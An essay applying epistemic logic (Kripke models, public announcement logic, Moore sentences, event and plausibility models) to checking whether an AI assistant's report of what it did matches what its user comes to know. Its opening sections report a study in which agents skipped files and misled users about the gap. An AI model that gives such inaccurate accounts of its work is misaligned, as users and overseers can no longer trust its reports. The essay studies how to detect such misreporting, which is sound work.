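# Checking whether what an AI assistant says it did matches what its user comes to know

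## The claim, the act and the user's knowledge

An AI assistant that can send messages, edit files and run programs usually ends a task by reporting what it did. The report often also states or assumes what someone now knows. For example, an assistant may write, "I told Ana that the backup failed, so she knows the report is lost." The word "so" is the only link between the message and what Ana, the user, is said to know.

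An *action description* is what the assistant says it did, including any effect on someone's knowledge that it states or implies. An *epistemic effect* is a change that an action makes to what someone knows or believes. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) define it similarly in *Epistemic Side Effects* and give everyday examples, such as when someone changes your password and you no longer know how to get into your account. They call such a change a side effect when it was not explicitly part of the actor's objective.

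Here f stands for "the backup failed" and r for "the report is lost". Whether the assistant's sentence is right depends on three questions: whether the act happened as described (act), whether an act of that kind would produce the described knowledge (effect), and whether Ana read, understood and accepted the message (uptake).

### One failure at a time

The three are separate because each can go wrong while the other two are in order.

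Suppose the assistant never wrote to Ana, but the backup software sent her an automatic alert. She read it, remembered that the report existed nowhere else, and concluded that it was lost. A message like the one the assistant describes would have been enough to inform her, and she now knows about the loss. The assistant's account is still false because it told her nothing, and the error will matter next time, when no alert goes out. False accounts of this sort are common enough to worry about. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that agents left files unread in 67.9% of file reviews, and misled the user about the gap in 80.4% of those.

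Now suppose the assistant sends the message, and Ana reads and believes all of it. She thinks she has a second copy of the report on her laptop, but a clean-up program deleted that copy last week, so the report is lost. The message contains nothing about the laptop. Ana therefore knows f (the backup failed) but not r (the report is lost). The effect fails because she could infer r from f only if she also knew that a failed backup means a lost report, and she doesn't.

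Uptake can fail even when Ana knows the backup was the only copy and the assistant sent exactly the message it describes. The message may sit unread under forty others. She may read it and think it is about last week's backup, or dismiss it because the assistant has raised false alarms before. It is also common outside computing for people to be told something and not learn it.

### Knowing and believing

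The assistant wrote "knows", which is stronger than "believes". In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, K_u F means that the user knows F, and B_u F means that the user believes F. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book is the field's foundational text, took truth to be the defining difference, because one can believe something false but cannot know it. Klassen and colleagues make the same distinction and leave aside whether knowledge also needs a justification.

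If knowledge has to be true, Ana can lose it without changing her mind. Suppose the report is lost at noon, and Ana knows this because she reads the message then. At one o'clock a technician recovers the report from an old disk and tells nobody. At two o'clock Ana still believes the report is lost, but r is now false, so K_u r is false too. An assistant that reports at two that "she knows the report is lost" is wrong, even though it sent the message and she understood it.

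Logicians call what the technician did ontic change. *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* distinguishes this change in the facts, such as turning over a coin, from epistemic change, which is change in beliefs. A well-known story from child psychology shows how the facts can change without a person's beliefs changing. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) models the story with two basic statements, "Sally is in the room" and "the marble is in the basket", and four events that change whether they are true. Sally does not observe the marble being moved, and a check of the final scene confirms that she still believes it is in the basket. Van Eijck, in *Dynamic Epistemic Logics*, gives the more everyday example of a voter who misses the news that the voting rules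 have changed.

This affects one half of the running example more than the other. The backup's failure is in the past and can't be undone, so once Ana knows f, she can lose that knowledge only by forgetting it or coming to doubt it. But the report could be recovered at any moment, and r would then be false. A check on K_u r therefore needs to specify a time. A read receipt from noon is poor evidence that Ana knows r at two o'clock.

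If knowledge were just true belief, Ana could also come to know something without learning anything. Suppose the report was safe, she wrongly believed it lost, and then the disk died. Her belief would now be true, so she would know r, and an assistant's claim that she knows it would be correct by accident. Hardly anyone would count this as knowledge, and it isn't knowledge on the possible-worlds account, which requires her information to rule out every situation in which r is false.

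### Two worlds that Ana cannot tell apart

The usual way to make this precise is a Kripke model, which is a set of possible situations, called worlds, with links showing which ones each person cannot rule out. The smallest model of Ana's ignorance before any message arrives has two worlds. The backup failed in w, the actual world, so f is true there, and it did not fail in v, where f is false. Ana cannot tell the two apart, so her links run from each world to the other and to itself.

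The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives the rule for reading knowledge off such a picture, here in the notation for Ana:

K_u F is true at a world if and only if F is true at every world to which Ana's links lead from there.

Ana's links from w lead to w and v. Since f is false at v, K_u f is false at w. The backup failed at w, and she does not know it. "Ana knows that the backup did not fail" is also false at w, because f is true there. So she does not know whether the backup failed. The same reasoning holds at v, so this is true at every world she considers possible. By the rule, she knows that she does not know whether the backup failed.

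Deleting v leaves only a world where f is true, so K_u f holds. The simplest logic of messages treats a truthful announcement that everyone hears and trusts as exactly this deletion. Its reduction axioms turn any claim about what holds after the announcement into one about what held before it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, communication changes people's information but not the facts, so the message leaves f as it was.

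A third world is enough to represent the assistant's own uncertainty. Suppose the backup failed in worlds 1 and 2 but not in world 3, and Ana read the message only in world 1, which is the actual world. Ana can tell world 1 from the others, but in world 2 she hasn't read the message, so she can't rule out world 3. The assistant knows that the backup failed but has no read receipt, so it can't tell world 1 from world 2. Both therefore know that the backup failed, but the assistant doesn't know that Ana knows, because it can't rule out world 2, where she doesn't. If the assistant says "She knows that the backup failed", the statement is true but the assistant has no grounds for it, and a checker who looks only at Ana will miss that.

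Belief needs its own set of links. Every world has a knowledge link to itself, which guarantees that whatever someone knows is true, but it need not have a belief link to itself. After the technician's find, r is false in the actual world, and Ana's belief link leads from there only to a world where r is true. She therefore believes r, and her beliefs rule out the actual world.

Putting the two sets of links together takes some care. Three common principles look harmless:

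- If someone does not know a thing, she knows that she does not know it.
- Whatever she knows, she also believes.
- Her beliefs do not contradict each other.

Suppose that at two o'clock Ana believes she knows that the report is lost. It isn't lost, so she doesn't know that it is. By the principle about ignorance, she knows that she doesn't know it, and so she also believes that she doesn't. She now believes both that she knows the report is lost and that she doesn't know it, which violates the principle of consistency. The three principles together therefore make it impossible for anyone to believe mistakenly that she knows something, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Voorbraak in 1993. A formal check that adopted all three would rule out Ana's situation, which is an ordinary one. The natural principle to drop is the one about ignorance, because Ana doesn't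 know that the report is lost and is unaware that she doesn't know it. Hintikka rejected that principle on other grounds.

### The perfect reasoner

Even with that repair, the model describes someone who reasons better than Ana. Suppose she knows f, and also knows that if the backup failed then the report is lost. Both statements are true in every world she considers possible, so r is true there as well, and by the rule she knows r. In the model, Ana automatically makes the inference that the assistant expressed with "so". Anyone in a Kripke model knows all the logical consequences of what she knows, however long the reasoning needed to reach them, including every theorem of the logic. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and Hintikka warned in 1962 that a person who knows one thing may fail to see that another follows from it. Klassen and colleagues add that people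 forget things and hold conflicting beliefs.

Ana's inference takes only one step, but people miss short steps too. She may read the message late at night, think about who should restart the backup software, and not think of the report until morning. Awareness logic, one of the proposed remedies, handles this by distinguishing implicit from explicit knowledge. Ana knows r implicitly if it follows from her information, and explicitly only if she is also aware of r. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) compared this remedy with three others and found that all four can describe the same states of mind in some settings but not in others, especially those that involve probability. The harder problem for anyone checking on an assistant is that awareness logic requires a list of what Ana is aware of, which nobody has.

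The idealisation can overstate what Ana knows but not understate it, provided the model leaves out nothing relevant that she knows. If a message would not give knowledge of r to a perfect reasoner with Ana's information, it will not give it to Ana, and the assistant's "so" fails. If the message would give a perfect reasoner that knowledge, it follows only that Ana could have worked out r.

### Which evidence bears on which question

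Klassen and colleagues stress that an agent's beliefs are largely unobservable. Asking Ana is the obvious solution, but if she did not already know, she would learn the news from the question "did you know that the report is lost?" Most of the available evidence therefore relies on a substitute for Ana: a formal model, other people, or a language model.

Evidence about the act is easier to find. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes three records that an AI agent leaves: its plan, its report, and the log of the tool calls it executed. The agent writes the first two, so the log is the record to check the report against. But a log entry for a sent message does not prove that the message arrived. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) instead compares agents' claims of completion with the resulting state of the system.

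A proof about what a user comes to know from a message is only as good as its model of the message and the listener. In the basic logic of announcements, everyone accepts what they hear without question, an assumption that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) calls unrealistic in many everyday situations. Klassen and colleagues suggest asking a sufficiently advanced language model what people would believe in a given scenario. That model would serve as a simulated listener and would have to keep a person's beliefs apart from the facts. A press release from Nature Asia, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives some reason to doubt that the models of that time could do so reliably.

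| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in dynamic epistemic logic, the logic of actions that change knowledge | Effect | The formulas match the real message and Ana's prior knowledge; she reasons perfectly and responds to the message as the logic prescribes |
| Model checking, in which a program tests a formula on a given Kripke model | Effect, for that one model | The same, and the model includes every possibility that matters |
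| Comparing the report with the execution log | Act | The log is complete, and the calls it records had their intended result |
| Probes, small classifiers that read information from a language model's internal activations | None directly; at most, whether the assistant's report fits its own internal information | The probe picks up that information and not something that merely accompanies it |
| Experiments that test people after a message | Effect and uptake, for people like the participants | Ana resembles the participants, and the test measures knowledge rather than guessing |
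| Simulated listeners | Effect and uptake, as an estimate | The language model responds as Ana would |

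## Proof for messages that everyone hears and trusts

If what the assistant writes is true, everyone concerned receives it at the same moment, and nobody doubts it, we can prove whether the message can give Ana the knowledge that the assistant claims. The proofs use public announcement logic, the simplest dynamic epistemic logic, which Plaza (1989) introduced in *Logics of Public Communications*. According to *Comments to 'logics of public communications'* (2007), the average publication in the field cites that paper in its first paragraphs.

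Plaza wanted a general method for puzzles in which people learn facts from what others say they know. In one puzzle, three children can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy. Child 1 says she does not know whether her forehead is muddy, child 2 says the same, and child 3 then says that he does know. There are eight possible combinations of muddy and clean foreheads at the start. The father's announcement removes the one with no mud. Child 1's statement removes the one in which only she is muddy, because she would then have seen two clean foreheads and known hers was muddy. Child 2's statement removes the two remaining combinations in which child 3 is clean. Child 3 is muddy in all four that are left, so he knows his forehead is muddy.

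### The rule for announcements

The logic adds one kind of formula to the logic of knowledge: [F!]G, "after F is truthfully announced to everyone, G holds". The rule for reading it is:

[F!]G is true at a world w if and only if F is false at w, or G is true at w after every world where F is false is removed from the model.

The surviving worlds keep their links and their facts.

Because of the first alternative in the rule, a checker could approve a false message. If the backup did not fail, f is false, and [f!]K_u r is true, as is [f!]G for any other G, because f cannot be truthfully announced. To certify the assistant's sentence, a checker must therefore show that f is true and that K_u r holds after f is announced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes this stronger statement as ⟨f!⟩K_u r. Plaza's original operator had the stronger meaning, and the weaker one became standard later.

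### Four axioms

We can use the reduction axioms to check [F!]G for all models at once, whereas drawing a model and deleting worlds checks it only for that model. In the table, ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", → "if … then" and ↔ "if and only if".

| After the announcement | Axiom | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| A basic fact p (an atom) | [F!]p ↔ (F → p) | A true announcement leaves the basic facts as they were. |
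| A conjunction | [F!](G ∧ H) ↔ ([F!]G ∧ [F!]H) | Two things both hold afterwards if and only if each of them does. |
| A negation | [F!]¬G ↔ (F → ¬[F!]G) | G is false afterwards if and only if announcing F, when F is true, does not make G true. |
| Knowledge | [F!]K_u G ↔ (F → K_u [F!]G) | The user knows G afterwards if and only if, when F is true, she knows beforehand that announcing F would make G true. |

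The main axiom is the one for knowledge. After the announcement, Ana can also rule out the worlds where F is false, but no others. For her to know G, G must hold after the announcement in every remaining world, which is what K_u [F!]G requires. "Or" and "if … then" need no axioms of their own because one can define them from "and" and "not".

The axiom for atoms removes the announcement, and in every other axiom the announcement precedes a smaller formula on the right-hand side than on the left, so applying the axioms repeatedly eventually produces a formula with no announcements.

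### What "so she knows" requires

The easy half of the running example is whether telling Ana that the backup failed makes her know that it failed:

1. [f!]K_u f ↔ (f → K_u [f!]f), by the axiom for knowledge.
2. [f!]f ↔ (f → f), by the axiom for atoms.
3. Hence [f!]K_u f ↔ (f → K_u(f → f)).

"If the backup failed, the backup failed" is a logical truth, and in these models Ana knows all logical truths. The last formula is therefore *valid*, meaning that it is true at every world of every model, whatever Ana believed earlier and whatever the facts about backups.

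The assistant claimed more than this, namely that she knows the report is lost:

1. [f!]K_u r ↔ (f → K_u [f!]r), by the axiom for knowledge.
2. [f!]r ↔ (f → r), by the axiom for atoms.
3. Hence [f!]K_u r ↔ (f → K_u(f → r)).

This one is not valid. Given that the backup failed, the message makes Ana know that the report is lost, if and only if she already knew that a failed backup means a lost report.

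If Ana believes she has a copy on her laptop, she does not learn from the message that the report is lost. Before the message, she cannot distinguish three worlds: the backup failed and the report is lost (the actual one), the backup failed but the laptop copy exists, and the backup worked. The message removes only the third. She now knows that the backup failed (f), but the report is safe in one of the two remaining worlds, so she does not know that it is lost (r). If she had known that the backup was the only copy, the model would not have included the laptop world, and after the same message she would have known r.

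The word "so" in the assistant's report has become K_u(f → r), the claim that Ana knew, before the message arrived, that if f is true then r is true. I think this is the most useful thing the logic offers a checker, because prior knowledge leaves evidence that newly gained knowledge does not.

Ana may have set up the backup herself, or mentioned a second copy in an earlier chat. The assistant can also ask her "Do you keep any other copies of the report?" before telling her that the report is lost, since the question does not reveal the loss.

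Plaza proved that the pattern holds for any F, however complicated, and any G about plain facts. After a true announcement of F, Ana knows G if and only if she knew beforehand that F implies G.

If Ana doesn't already know that f → r, the assistant can tell her with a second message, "and the backup was the only copy". In this logic, announcing F and then G provably has the same effect as the single announcement "F, and after F is announced, G". Here the first message does not affect the truth of the second, so the pair amounts to announcing f ∧ (f → r), which is equivalent to f ∧ r. The axioms reduce [(f ∧ r)!]K_u r to (f ∧ r) → K_u((f ∧ r) → r), which is valid. After both messages, the assistant's "so" is therefore justified even if Ana did not previously know that f → r.

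The announcement so far has had no speaker. Plaza uses a stricter rule for messages from a particular participant. When the assistant, a, honestly announces f, the listeners delete every world where a does not *know* f. Ana still learns that the backup failed, because [K_a f!]K_u f reduces to K_a f → K_u(K_a f → f), which holds because whatever anyone knows is true. She also learns that the assistant knew it. If the assistant only guessed, its message is not an announcement of this kind, and the proof does not cover it even if the guess was right.

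### "You don't know this yet, but the backup failed"

This is a natural way to break bad news, and it has a peculiar logic. Write m for f ∧ ¬K_u f, "the backup failed and you do not know it". Sentences of this form are Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who puzzled over the first-person version, "p is true but I do not believe p". One might expect that telling Ana m makes her know m. The axioms give a different result:

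1. [m!]K_u m ↔ (m → K_u [m!]m), by the axiom for knowledge.
2. [m!]m ↔ ([m!]f ∧ [m!]¬K_u f), by the axiom for conjunction.
3. [m!]f ↔ (m → f), by the axiom for atoms. This is a logical truth, since f is one half of m.
4. [m!]¬K_u f ↔ (m → ¬[m!]K_u f), by the axiom for negation.
5. [m!]K_u f ↔ (m → K_u(m → f)), by the axioms for knowledge and atoms. This is valid, since Ana knows the logical truth m → f.
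6. Line 5 makes ¬[m!]K_u f false everywhere, so line 4 shrinks to ¬m. With lines 2 and 3, [m!]m ↔ ¬m.
7. Putting this into line 1 gives [m!]K_u m ↔ (m → K_u ¬m).
8. Whatever Ana knows is true, so K_u ¬m cannot hold where m does. Hence [m!]K_u m ↔ ¬m.

The formula is true only where m was false before the announcement, and nobody could have announced m truthfully there. A true announcement of m therefore never makes Ana know m.

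In the two-world model, m is true only at the world where the backup failed. Announcing m deletes the other world, so Ana comes to know f. She does not come to know m as worded, because its second half is now false. Plaza's description of a message allows for this, because what everyone knows at the next moment is that the speaker knew the sentence to be true *at the moment of speaking*. A checker that copies messages into a list of "things the user knows" gets Moore sentences wrong. It would do better to record that the sentence was true when the assistant sent it.

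Ana cannot come to know m in any other way either. If she knew both halves, she would know f and also know that she does not know f. Since anything known is true, she would then both know f and not know it, which is a contradiction. *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* (Holliday and Icard, 2010) connects this with Fitch's paradox of knowability, the result that if some truth is unknown, then some truth is unknowable. A report that Ana "knows that the backup failed and that she doesn't know it" is therefore false whatever the log contains.

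### Which sentences survive their own announcement

A formula F is *successful* if [F!]F is valid, meaning that F always remains true after a true announcement of it. F is *self-refuting* if it is always false afterwards. Plain facts are successful. *Bimodal logics with contingency and accident* (2018) proves that the Moore sentence is self-refuting, using reduction axioms alone, without drawing models. It also proves that the negation of a Moore sentence is successful. In the running example, the negation is "if the backup had failed, you would know". If that is true and Ana has heard of no failure, she can conclude that the backup worked, and the sentence remains true.

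Checking the parts of a sentence separately does not show whether the whole sentence is successful. "The backup failed" is successful. "You do not know that the backup failed" is also successful, at least for a listener who is aware that she does not know, because it tells her nothing new. Joining the two with "and" gives m, which is not successful.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Ditmarsch and Kooi showed in 2006 that a formula is successful if it combines basic facts and their negations using only "and", "or", "knows", common knowledge and a restricted form of announcement. In practice, a message about the facts and what people do know is successful, while a message about what someone doesn't know may not be. Some messages that don't meet this condition are still successful, such as "you do not know that the backup failed".

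Some sentences are neither successful nor self-refuting, because whether they stay true once heard depends on what the listener already knows. Suppose the assistant writes, "The backup failed, and you do not know that the report is lost", or f ∧ ¬K_u r. If Ana thinks there may be a laptop copy, the sentence is still true after she reads it. If she knows that the backup was the only copy, she infers that the report is lost, and the sentence becomes false. The outcome again depends on whether K_u(f → r) holds. Holliday and Icard discuss formulas of exactly this form and call them Moorean, since they behave like Moore sentences given some background knowledge. Their main theorem is that, for a single listener who is aware of what she believes and doesn't believe, every unsuccessful formula is Moorean in this sense, even if its wording hides this. They also fully describe the forms that successful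 and self-refuting formulas take for such a listener.

With two or more people, there are other sources of failure. Plaza's example of a sentence that becomes false when announced has two agents, and it fits the backup story. Suppose the software sends Ana a confirmation when a backup works and nothing when it fails. The assistant knows whether the backup worked, but not whether a confirmation has reached her. It writes, "I know that you don't know whether the backup worked." If the backup had worked, the assistant could not have been sure that she didn't know, because she might have read the confirmation. Ana therefore concludes that the backup failed. The message is now false because she knows the result, even though the message didn't state it.

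*Characterizing Successful Formulas* (2012) extends part of the single-listener analysis to several agents. But *True Lies* (2016) reports that researchers had long searched without success for a general description of the self-refuting formulas for several agents. A checker can still decide any individual case by testing whether [F!]F is valid, though this can take a lot of computation.

A true statement can become false after repeated announcements. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) defines formulas that become false within some number of announcements, and *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) also studies repeated announcements of the same formula. In the muddy children puzzle, if all three children are muddy, "none of us knows whether she is muddy" is still true after its first announcement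 but false after its second. An assistant that keeps posting the same statement about who doesn't know what can therefore be right twice and wrong the third time.

### Why rewriting always works, and what it costs

The derivations above are instances of the reduction theorem: every formula with announcements is provably equivalent to one without them, unless it involves common knowledge. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) shows that the rewriting always ends by assigning each formula a number that drops at every step. For example, [f!]r gets 3, and its replacement f → r gets 2.

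The theorem makes it easy to prove that the logic is complete, meaning that every valid formula has a proof. It lets us rewrite any valid formula with announcements as one without them. Each step is an equivalence, so the result is also valid. The result belongs to the ordinary logic of knowledge, which was already known to be complete, so it has a proof. Reversing the rewriting steps turns that proof into a proof of the original formula. Plaza also showed that any formula that is not valid fails in some finite model. A claim about the effect of a message therefore has either a proof or a finite counterexample, such as the three worlds with the laptop.

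Rewriting can make formulas much longer. For example, [F!]K_u p becomes F → K_u(F → p), which contains F twice. If F is itself [G!]K_u q, rewriting it gives two copies of G, so the whole formula contains four. Ten levels of nesting produce 1,024 copies of the innermost announced formula, and twenty produce over a million.

A program need not write the long formula out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Lutz (2006) with the results on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in at least one situation. (A formula is valid when its negation is not satisfiable.) For one person the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to verify but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For several people it is PSPACE-complete, so a program can solve it with a modest amount of memory but may need a long time. Satisfiability has the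 same complexity in the logic of knowledge without announcements. According to Holliday and Icard, testing whether a formula is successful is about as hard. It is coNP-complete for one person, which means that a proposed counterexample is quick to verify but may be hard to find, and PSPACE-complete for several.

Checking a formula against one given model is much easier, and the time it takes grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Software for such checks relies on this.

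### Common knowledge

Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben both know that the report is lost and must agree on who will rewrite it. That knowledge may not be enough. If Ana isn't sure that Ben knows, she may wait for him to find out, and if Ben isn't sure that Ana knows that he knows, he may wait too. A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A basic fact f becomes common knowledge once someone announces it to all, so the formula [f!]C f is valid, where C stands for common knowledge. The same is true of every successful formula.

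The reduction theorem no longer holds when C is added to the language. For example, [f!]C r has no equivalent without announcements. Evaluating C r after the message requires following chains of links of any length through only the worlds where f is true, and the ordinary common knowledge operator cannot impose that restriction. Van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi solved this in 2006 with a *relativised* operator that includes the restriction, and a reduction theorem does hold for it.

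The logic with ordinary common knowledge is still complete, but the proof is different. It has a special rule for deriving common knowledge after an announcement. To show that announcing F makes G common knowledge, the prover must find a condition H such that announcing F makes G true wherever H holds, and everyone knows H wherever H and F both hold. It then follows that G becomes common knowledge wherever H holds. Satisfiability becomes EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case, but checking a given model remains easy.

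The formula [f!]C f is valid, but it describes public announcements, and an email waiting in an inbox is not one. The formula implies that after the message the assistant knows that Ana knows about the backup. An assistant that emails Ana and has no read receipt does not know this.

### What the proofs take for granted

Plaza listed the conditions under which the method applies, and each corresponds to something that can go wrong between the assistant and Ana.

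The message must be true, and the speaker must know that it is. If the message is false, every formula of the form [F!]G holds trivially, so the proof establishes nothing. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld independently developed a similar logic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their logic also covers untrue announcements, but it describes belief rather than knowledge.

Everyone must receive the message. Plaza excluded messages that arrive late, get lost, change on the way or reach an eavesdropper. The four axioms above do not cover private messages or uncertain delivery, but event models do.

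Listeners must also accept the message completely. If Ana dismisses it as another false alarm, she deletes no worlds, and the valid formula [f!]K_u f describes an update that did not happen. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) contrasts announcing that something is true, which eliminates every possibility to the contrary, with announcing that it *might* be true, which eliminates none. If an assistant writes "the backup may have failed", the proof for "the backup failed" does not apply.

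Plaza's listeners forget nothing and reason perfectly. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, give a rule of thumb for when that idealisation is safe. Someone planning against an opponent should assume that the opponent has worked out everything he could, because the plan must succeed even then. With allies, it is safer to allow for lapses. Ana is the assistant's ally, and if the assistant relies on the idealisation, it may not tell her something she needed to hear.

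Finally, Plaza assumed that all participants start from the same model, containing the same possibilities, and that the description of their communications is complete. The axioms don't test either assumption. An assistant that has never heard of Ana's laptop will leave the laptop world out of its model, find K_u(f → r) true there, and conclude by correct steps that she knows the report is lost.

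## Proof for private, false and loosely described messages

A public announcement deletes the same worlds for everyone, so it can't represent a message that Ana reads and Ben never hears of. It also can't represent a false message, and it needs one definite sentence, whereas an assistant may report only "I followed up with Ana". To cover these cases, the logic has to describe the act as well as the sentence, including what each person notices of the act.

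### Event models

An *event model* describes an action as a set of possible events. Each event has a *precondition*, a formula that must be true for the event to happen. For each person, the model also links each event to the events she considers possible when it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the idea to Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1998), who saw that uncertainty about what has just happened can have the same structure as uncertainty about the facts.

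*Product update* combines a Kripke model with an event model to give the situation after the action:

- The new worlds are pairs (w, e), where w is an old world and e is an event whose precondition is true at w.
- A person's links lead from (w, e) to (w′, e′) if and only if they led from w to w′ in the Kripke model and from e to e′ in the event model.
- The basic facts at (w, e) are those at w.

A public announcement of F is the simplest event model. It has one event, with F as its precondition, and everyone has a link from that event to itself.

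### A message that only Ana reads

Suppose the assistant tells Ana privately that the backup failed (f), and Ben thinks nothing has happened. Before the message there are two worlds, which neither Ana nor Ben can tell apart: f is true in w, the actual world, and false in v.

The event model has two events, e and n. In e, the assistant tells Ana that the backup failed. The precondition of e is f, since we assume for now that the assistant is truthful. In n, nothing happens, and the precondition is a formula that is always true. Ana notices which event occurs, so her links lead from e to e and from n to n. Ben's links lead from both events to n.

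There are four possible pairs, but (v, e) drops out because f is false at v.

| New world | f | Ana's links lead to | Ben's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w, e), the actual world | true | (w, e) | (w, n) and (v, n) |
| (w, n) | true | (w, n) and (v, n) | (w, n) and (v, n) |
| (v, n) | false | (w, n) and (v, n) | (w, n) and (v, n) |

At the actual world, Ana's only link leads to a world where f is true, so she knows f. Ben considers only the other two worlds possible. In both, Ana has a link to (v, n), where f is false, so she does not know f there. Ben therefore believes that Ana doesn't know about the backup. The message made this belief false without changing anything in Ben's mind.

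Ana also knows that Ben believes this, because her only link leads back to the actual world. The model therefore applies only if the message was private and Ana knew it was. If she thinks the assistant copied Ben in, we have to add another event to the model.

### The axiom for knowledge

Three of the four reduction axioms for announcements carry over, with the precondition of the event in place of the announced formula. The axiom for knowledge has to allow for events that a person can't tell apart:

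[E,e]K_u G ↔ (pre(e) → K_u[E,e′]G for every event e′ to which u's links lead from e)

The user knows G after event e if and only if, when e can happen, she knows beforehand that G would be true after every event she would consider possible when e happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who watches a friend become elated during a phone call. She can't hear the news, but any news that would elate him is good, so she knows his news is good.

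Ana's only link from e leads back to e, so for her this is the axiom for announcements, and the earlier proofs still apply. They show that [E,e]K_u f is valid and that [E,e]K_u r reduces to f → K_u(f → r). Privacy affects only what people know about each other.

Ben's links give beliefs, but the axiom has the same form:

1. [E,e]B_b ¬K_u f ↔ (f → B_b[E,n]¬K_u f), because his only link from e leads to n.
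2. [E,n]¬K_u f ↔ ¬K_u f, because n changes nothing.
3. Hence [E,e]B_b ¬K_u f ↔ (f → B_b ¬K_u f).

After the message, then, Ben believes that Ana doesn't know if and only if he believed it before.

The same two events can represent a missing read receipt. Let n now mean that Ana reads nothing, and suppose that the assistant, a, knows that the backup failed but can't tell e from n. Its links lead from e to both events, so the axiom gives two conditions:

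1. [E,e]K_a K_u f ↔ (f → (K_a[E,e]K_u f ∧ K_a[E,n]K_u f)).
2. [E,e]K_u f is valid, as shown above, so the first condition always holds.
3. [E,n]K_u f ↔ K_u f, since Ana learns nothing from n.
4. Hence [E,e]K_a K_u f ↔ (f → K_a K_u f).

After sending the message, the assistant knows that Ana knows f if and only if it knew this before sending it. Without a receipt or a reply, wording the message more carefully does not change this.

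### Other arrangements of the same message

A checker can represent many kinds of partial secrecy by changing the events and links. Suppose Ben sees the assistant telling Ana how the backup went but can't hear the answer. The checker represents this with two events, "it failed" and "it worked", which Ana can tell apart but Ben can't. Afterwards, Ben knows that Ana knows whether the backup failed, but he doesn't know whether it did.

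In a more elaborate case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person privately learns that something is true while everyone else is led to think that she privately learned the opposite. This takes three events: what really happens, what the others think happens, and the non-event that they think everyone else sees. In the backup story, Ben would falsely believe that the backup worked, that Ana knows it worked, and that she thinks he has heard nothing.

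An assistant's report that it "kept the team informed" could describe any of these arrangements. They differ in what Ben knows about Ana, and this matters if he has to decide whether to warn her.

The reduction theorem and the completeness proof carry over from announcements to these messages, but checking takes more computation. Checking a formula against one given model is easy for announcements but PSPACE-complete for these messages, according to a result by Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013) reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The models can also grow quickly. If Ana may or may not have read each of ten messages, one original world can become as many as 1,024.

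### When the message is false

Suppose the backup failed (f), but the assistant writes to Ana that it worked. Modelling this message as an announcement is useless to a checker, because every formula of the form [¬f!]G is true when f is true. An event model can separate what happens from what Ana thinks is happening. Let t be a true report that the backup worked, with precondition ¬f, and let l be the false report, with precondition f. Ana takes every such report to be true, so her links from both events lead to t.

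1. [E,l]B_u ¬f ↔ (f → B_u[E,t]¬f), because Ana's only link from l leads to t.
2. [E,t]¬f ↔ (¬f → ¬f), by the axioms for negation and atoms.
3. Hence [E,l]B_u ¬f is valid.

She believes that the backup worked, exactly as if the report had been true.

The precondition of l can also include the assistant's state of mind. If the assistant knows that the backup failed, the message is a lie. If it believes that the backup worked, the message is an honest mistake, and if it has no opinion, the message is a bluff. Ana's links lead to t in all three cases, so she believes the same thing about the backup in each. So a checker who learns that Ana has been misled can't tell from her beliefs whether the assistant lied.

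This treatment works only if Ana still considered it possible that the backup worked. Suppose she has seen an automatic alert and believes f. In every world she considers possible, f is true, so t can't happen there and [E,t]G is true for every G. After the message, the model leaves her with no possible worlds and, by the axiom, she believes every G, including that the report is lost, that it is safe, and any contradiction.

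The same thing happens when a true message contradicts a false belief. If Ana believes that the backup worked and the assistant truthfully tells her that it failed, the update leaves her believing everything. A program that relied on this model would approve any claim about what she now believes. This is a serious gap, because correcting a user's mistake is one of the main reasons to send a message.

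One remedy is to have Ana accept a message if it is compatible with what she believes and ignore it otherwise. The model then needs one event for accepting and one for ignoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the theorem behind this remedy. If listeners are aware of what they don't believe, announcing that F is true *and compatible with everyone's beliefs* never makes anyone's beliefs inconsistent. But a listener of this kind never changes her mind. For Ana to give up a false belief, the model must also include what she would believe instead.

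### Beliefs that can give way

A *plausibility model* supplies this by ranking the worlds. Someone knows F if F is true in every world consistent with her information, and believes F if it is true in the most plausible of those worlds. The less plausible worlds stay in the model, so she can fall back on them if she turns out to be wrong.

After Ana learns that the backup failed, she considers two worlds possible. In the actual world the report is lost (r), and in the other the copy on her laptop still exists. She finds the second more plausible, so she believes that the report is safe. The assistant then writes, "The copy on your laptop is gone too." If she trusts this message, the first world becomes more plausible to her and she believes r. She still hasn't ruled out the second world, so K_u r remains false. If she then opens the laptop and sees that the file is missing, the link between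 the worlds disappears and she knows r.

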